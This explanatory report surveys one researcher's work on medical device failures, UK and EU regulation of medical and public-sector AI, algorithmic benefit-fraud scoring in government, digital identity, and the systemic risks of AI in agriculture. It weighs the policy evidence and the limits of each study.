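The clinicians tended to trust devices completely until they had a reason to doubt them. One participant said that "99.9% of clinicians wouldn't expect a device to fail". Once they suspected a fault, they wanted to switch everything off. The group with the ventilators discussed disconnecting all the patients, even though they needed machines to breathe. Staff who understood the devices better might have found a middle course, but the clinicians said they had never been trained for such an event.

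Many failures never reach a regulator. Clinicians said they had no time to report them, and participants disagreed about whether reporting was compulsory. One described a 35-year-old woman with diabetes who died unexpectedly while using an insulin pump. Her husband threw the pump away before anyone examined it, so nobody could tell whether it had contributed to her death. In another case, staff performed an emergency caesarean on the wrong woman because a monitoring system had assigned another baby's readings to her.

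Clinicians thought manufacturers should monitor devices after sale, while manufacturers considered clinicians responsible for patients with devices in their bodies. The researchers recommended that hospitals treat cyberattacks as major incidents, with plans that prioritise the patients who depend most on the affected technology. They also wanted better training, short practical guides from manufacturers and more contact between regulators and clinical teams.

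The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small, may not be representative, and lacked specialties such as radiology and oncology. They recruited participants largely through their own networks, so people already worried about medical technology were probably more likely to take part. The cases are also unverified anecdotes. The study therefore cannot show how often devices fail, but one case, in which an insulin pump was never examined, is enough to show that the reporting system can miss a possible device-related death.

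### UK rules on medical software in 2026

When REG-MEDTECH began, Britain's medical device rules contained few provisions aimed specifically at software or AI. *Chapter 10* (2022), part of the outcome of a government consultation, acknowledged this. The rules date from 2002 and were still the basic framework in June 2026, according to McAdams's *MHRA publishes draft regulations for medical device reform* (2026).

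The UK government has begun to update its medical device regulations, starting with new requirements for manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, which took effect in 2025. On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations on what manufacturers must do before sale, which would strengthen the requirements for software, as Hill (2026) reports in *MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument*. The draft regulations would also update the classification rules and could move some devices into a different class, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026).

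Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* advises manufacturers to consider whether they could use predetermined change control plans. In these plans, manufacturers describe the software changes they expect to make and how they will test them. Once a plan is approved, they can make those changes without a new assessment each time. The maker of the diabetes app could use one to retrain its software on new data, though probably not to have the app start controlling a pump. The plans cannot cover changes that an attacker makes to the software.

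British rules may also matter less than they appear to. According to Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026), about 90% of devices on the market in Great Britain rely on CE marking, which shows that they meet EU requirements. In February 2026 the MHRA proposed to recognise the mark indefinitely. If it does, the EU will continue to decide how most devices are classified and assessed before they reach British patients, and the UK will have more influence over devices once they are in use.

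An independent commission led by doctors reviewed AI separately and published its recommendations in September 2026. The government accepted all 44 the following month, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). In its strategy for 2030, also from October, the MHRA promises an "adaptive framework" for AI as a medical device, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). The agency is trying out its approach in the AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI devices under its supervision. The next phase will focus on monitoring devices after they go on sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Applications for that phase opened in October 2026.

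## What has Brass argued about AI and government use of data?

Governments regulate software that companies sell, such as the intelligent medical devices Brass studied, and also use similar software in their own services. Brass wrote about this government use in 2019 with Michael Veale, a specialist in technology law at UCL. In 2021 she co-wrote articles on digital identity and on AI in farming, forestry and fishing. All three works predate ChatGPT, and the AI they discuss is mostly software trained for a single task.

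### From research to daily decisions

Public bodies hold records on everyone who pays tax, goes to school or appears in court. They collect this "administrative data" to run their services, but Oliver (2024) explains in *Two sides of the same coin* that it is also useful for research. A researcher might use benefit records to find out whether a new rule pushed claimants into debt. The result describes claimants as a group, and ministers can choose whether to act on it.

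*Administration by Algorithm* (Veale and Brass, 2019) examines a newer use of these records, in which public bodies build models from them, often with machine learning, to help make day-to-day decisions about running services. A mistake in one of these models can affect a particular person the same day, whereas a mistake in a research study may mislead a minister but other researchers have time to find it.

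Veale and Brass wrote a chapter of Yeung and Lodge's *Algorithmic Regulation*, a book on how public bodies and companies use algorithms to make decisions. They distinguish automation systems, which carry out routine steps, from augmentation systems, which help officials use their judgement. They also ask whether machine learning continues "e-government", the earlier move to put public services online. It may not, because a machine learning model derives its own rules from past cases, while an online form leaves the rules for deciding a claim unchanged. Officials may also be unable to say why a model scored one person higher than another.

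### One model at three levels

Veale and Brass analyse the problem at three levels of government, which they call macro, meso and "street-level". Suppose a council wants to find fraudulent housing benefit claims. It trains a model on past claims that investigators judged honest or fraudulent. The model scores each new claim, and staff investigate those with the highest scores.

At the macro level, which is government-wide strategy and best practice, the paper covers new ways to coordinate public bodies, new rights and obligations that apply to all of them, and new capacities. Decisions at this level determine whether the council may link its claims to national tax records, what it must tell claimants and whether anyone in central government can advise it. Without that advice, each council would have to discover the same problems itself.

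The managers who run the benefits service work at the meso level, where they turn policy into practice. Veale and Brass discuss how to balance quality assurance with accountability, and how to monitor a system's performance. A manager can check the model's quality by counting how often it is right about old claims. To be accountable, the manager must also be able to explain to a claimant or a court why the council opened an investigation, and the most accurate model may be the hardest to explain. Monitoring is also difficult, because staff who investigate only the claims the model flags will never learn what fraud it missed. To find out, they would have to investigate some other claims at random, which takes time and troubles honest people.

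A frontline officer decides what to do about a flagged claim. The officer may know that the claimant's income looks suspicious in the data only because it varies with shift work. But the officer has a reason to follow the model anyway, because they would have to justify overruling it if they turned out to be wrong, whereas they could blame the software for a mistake made by following it.

The officer's role also matters legally, because data protection law gives people special safeguards against significant decisions that are solely automated. The UK loosened the restrictions on such decisions in 2025 but kept safeguards, including the right to have a person review the result. If an officer approves every score without much thought, the council might argue that a human made the decision and that the safeguards do not apply. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, republished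 by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, warns that such rubber-stamping is likely to spread in the public sector. Courts can examine whether a person had a meaningful role in the decision. In a case about Uber drivers who lost their work, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal found no meaningful human input, partly because the staff did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome.

### Why the technical choices are political

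Veale and Brass conclude that efforts to manage and standardise machine learning in government raise concerns about governments' skills, capacities, processes and practices. They expect the form these take to have "value-laden, political consequences".

In the fraud model, for example, suppose the council receives 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and has to choose the score at which it will investigate. With a high cut-off, the model flags 300 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent. With a lower cut-off, it flags 1,200, of which 170 are fraudulent. The council catches 50 more frauds with the lower cut-off, but it also investigates 850 more honest claimants, or 17 for each extra fraud. A data scientist can calculate these figures, but whether catching the extra frauds justifies investigating those claimants is a political question. If nobody at the council realises that there is a choice,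 the council will end up using the supplier's default cut-off.

The training data involves a similar choice. The council's records contain only the fraud that investigators found. If they looked hardest in one neighbourhood, the model will probably give high scores to people who live there.

Others also doubted that governments were ready. In the same book, Andrews (2019), in *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, asks whether the UK had enough administrative capacity, and stresses that large technology companies know far more than the governments and regulators dealing with them. Alex Griffiths, another contributor to Yeung and Lodge's book, studied attempts to use data to decide which organisations to inspect. The system at the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, performed poorly, and an algorithmic approach to prioritising the Quality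 Assurance Agency's reviews of higher education failed. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Public Services*, later identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused. We can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing how many systems continued, but failures were clearly not rare accidents.

There is still a case for the council's model. Human investigators also choose whom to suspect, often without recording why, and two of them may treat the same claim differently. A model can at least be tested on thousands of cases and its errors counted. But the council benefits from this only if it has people who can run the tests and managers who will act on the results, so the argument for using models also depends on the skills Veale and Brass worried about.

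### UK oversight in 2026

Several of the concerns from 2019 recur in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report published on 14 September 2026 by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions.

Coordination across government is still weak. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, and it called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Accountability is still a problem because AI systems are opaque and people often do not know that one has affected them. A claimant who does not know about the fraud model can hardly challenge its score. The committee's examples include the use of AI to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

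The committee's agreement with the 2019 book is not fully independent, because Karen Yeung, one of the book's editors, was the committee's special adviser. But the committee also took evidence from many others, including technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI.

Some of the committee's concerns are newer, since it had to consider general-purpose models and AI agents as well as software for a single task. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A council could be liable for a fault in a model it did not build and cannot inspect. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

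It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Even if Parliament passes a bill, councils will need staff who can question a supplier about its model.

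### Digital identity

Anand and Brass (2021), in *Responsible innovation for digital identity systems*, argue that the usual ways of governing digital identity leave out the people who have to use it. One of their main examples is Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, which had enrolled more than 90% of the population while Parliament was still discussing a data protection bill. Aadhaar uses biometrics such as fingerprints to prevent duplicate identities, but this can exclude manual labourers and older people. It was also supposed to reduce fraud in food aid by checking recipients' identities, but most of the losses happened before the food reached them. Anand and Brass propose a "responsible innovation" framework with four principles: anticipating consequences, reflecting on one's own assumptions, including those affected and responding to what they say. For Aadhaar, this could have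 meant passing a data protection law first, putting civil society on the governing board and appointing an independent auditor. Anand and Brass acknowledge that consultation can become a box-ticking exercise. Their framework is also voluntary, so it would have the least effect on the organisations that benefit most from collecting people's data.

### AI in farming, forestry and fishing

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021) covers farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources. Brass is one of its 15 authors, so its claims are a joint position and it is hard to tell which originated with her. It is by far her most cited work. Rankless, a site that uses data from a public index of research, attributes 221 of her 425 citations to it.

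Investors put $8.5 billion into AI companies in these sectors between 2007 and 2020, mostly in agriculture, according to co-author Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*. The US had the most companies, but investment in China was almost 3.5 times as large.

By systemic risks, the authors mean risks that arise from interactions between people, machines and the environment, and that can spread from one part of a system to others. They name four:

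- algorithmic bias and "allocative harms", which occur when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly
- unequal access to the technology and its benefits
- failures that cascade through connected systems, and disruptions from outside, such as cyberattacks
- trade-offs between efficiency and resilience, the ability to withstand shocks

A working-paper version, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), explains how these could come about. A company may train a model on a large farm with plenty of data and then sell it to small farms, where its advice is wrong. Something similar may have happened in Indonesia, where forest and carbon models developed in Australia caused controversy. Larger farms also gain more from automation, because they can spread the cost over more land.

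Cascading failures can start even if every farm is well run. Connected farms send their data elsewhere for analysis, so a fault or an attack could disrupt many of them at once and then affect the food supply. This argument draws on the theory of "normal accidents", the idea that complex and closely linked systems will sometimes fail even when each part is well managed.

The fourth risk can arise when the technology works as intended. Software that maximises the yield of one crop encourages farmers to plant more of it on larger and simpler fields. Yields rise, but the land supports fewer species, and a single pest or drought can do much more damage.

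Galaz and colleagues call many of these risks tentative and difficult to quantify. The investment figures show where the money went, but they are weak evidence about harm. The working paper also included a fifth risk, misinformation about the environment, and Galaz and colleagues warned that some of the studies behind it had not yet been peer reviewed. They had firmer evidence that others were neglecting the subject. In 186 documents on AI ethics, the environment came up far less than issues such as transparency and bias.

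They also thought that existing technical standards on AI and proposed regulations did little about failures that spread between organisations. The standards mostly covered how organisations should manage known problems such as bias, and the regulations mostly protected individuals, for instance from unsafe products. They recommended a mix of public and private rules that can change along with the technology and the ecosystems, citing Brass and Sowell's article on connected devices in support.

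"Systemic risk" has since taken on another meaning in the EU's AI Act, which uses it for large-scale threats from general-purpose AI. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) uses the term in this sense and includes loss of control over AI among its 13 categories. Searches found no publications or public statements by Brass on advanced AI, alignment or catastrophic risk, and nothing on AI from 2024 to 2026 except the workshop study on medical technology.

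### Standards for the EU's AI Act

The standards that Galaz and colleagues discussed in 2021 were voluntary and had little legal weight. The AI Act gives new standards a much larger role. It sets general requirements for high-risk AI, such as human oversight and accuracy, and European standards bodies are turning these into technical specifications. The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.

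Companies can still choose not to follow these standards, but they must then make their own case that they comply with the law. Once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

This gives standards committees influence over the questions that Veale and Brass raised. For example, the Act covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Somebody has to specify what human oversight means for an official looking at a score, including what information the official needs and how to overrule the system. Existing international standards do not settle all of these questions. The Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different aims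 from the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith wrote that the standards would not be ready by the original deadline of August 2026. The hundreds of experts taking part, from 35 countries, had argued over working methods and who could participate. Smith saw a conflict between finishing quickly and producing sound standards that most participants could accept.

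In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards to arrive that year, and it would then have to review them before listing them. In July the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but people who apply for benefits will wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protections against faulty systems.
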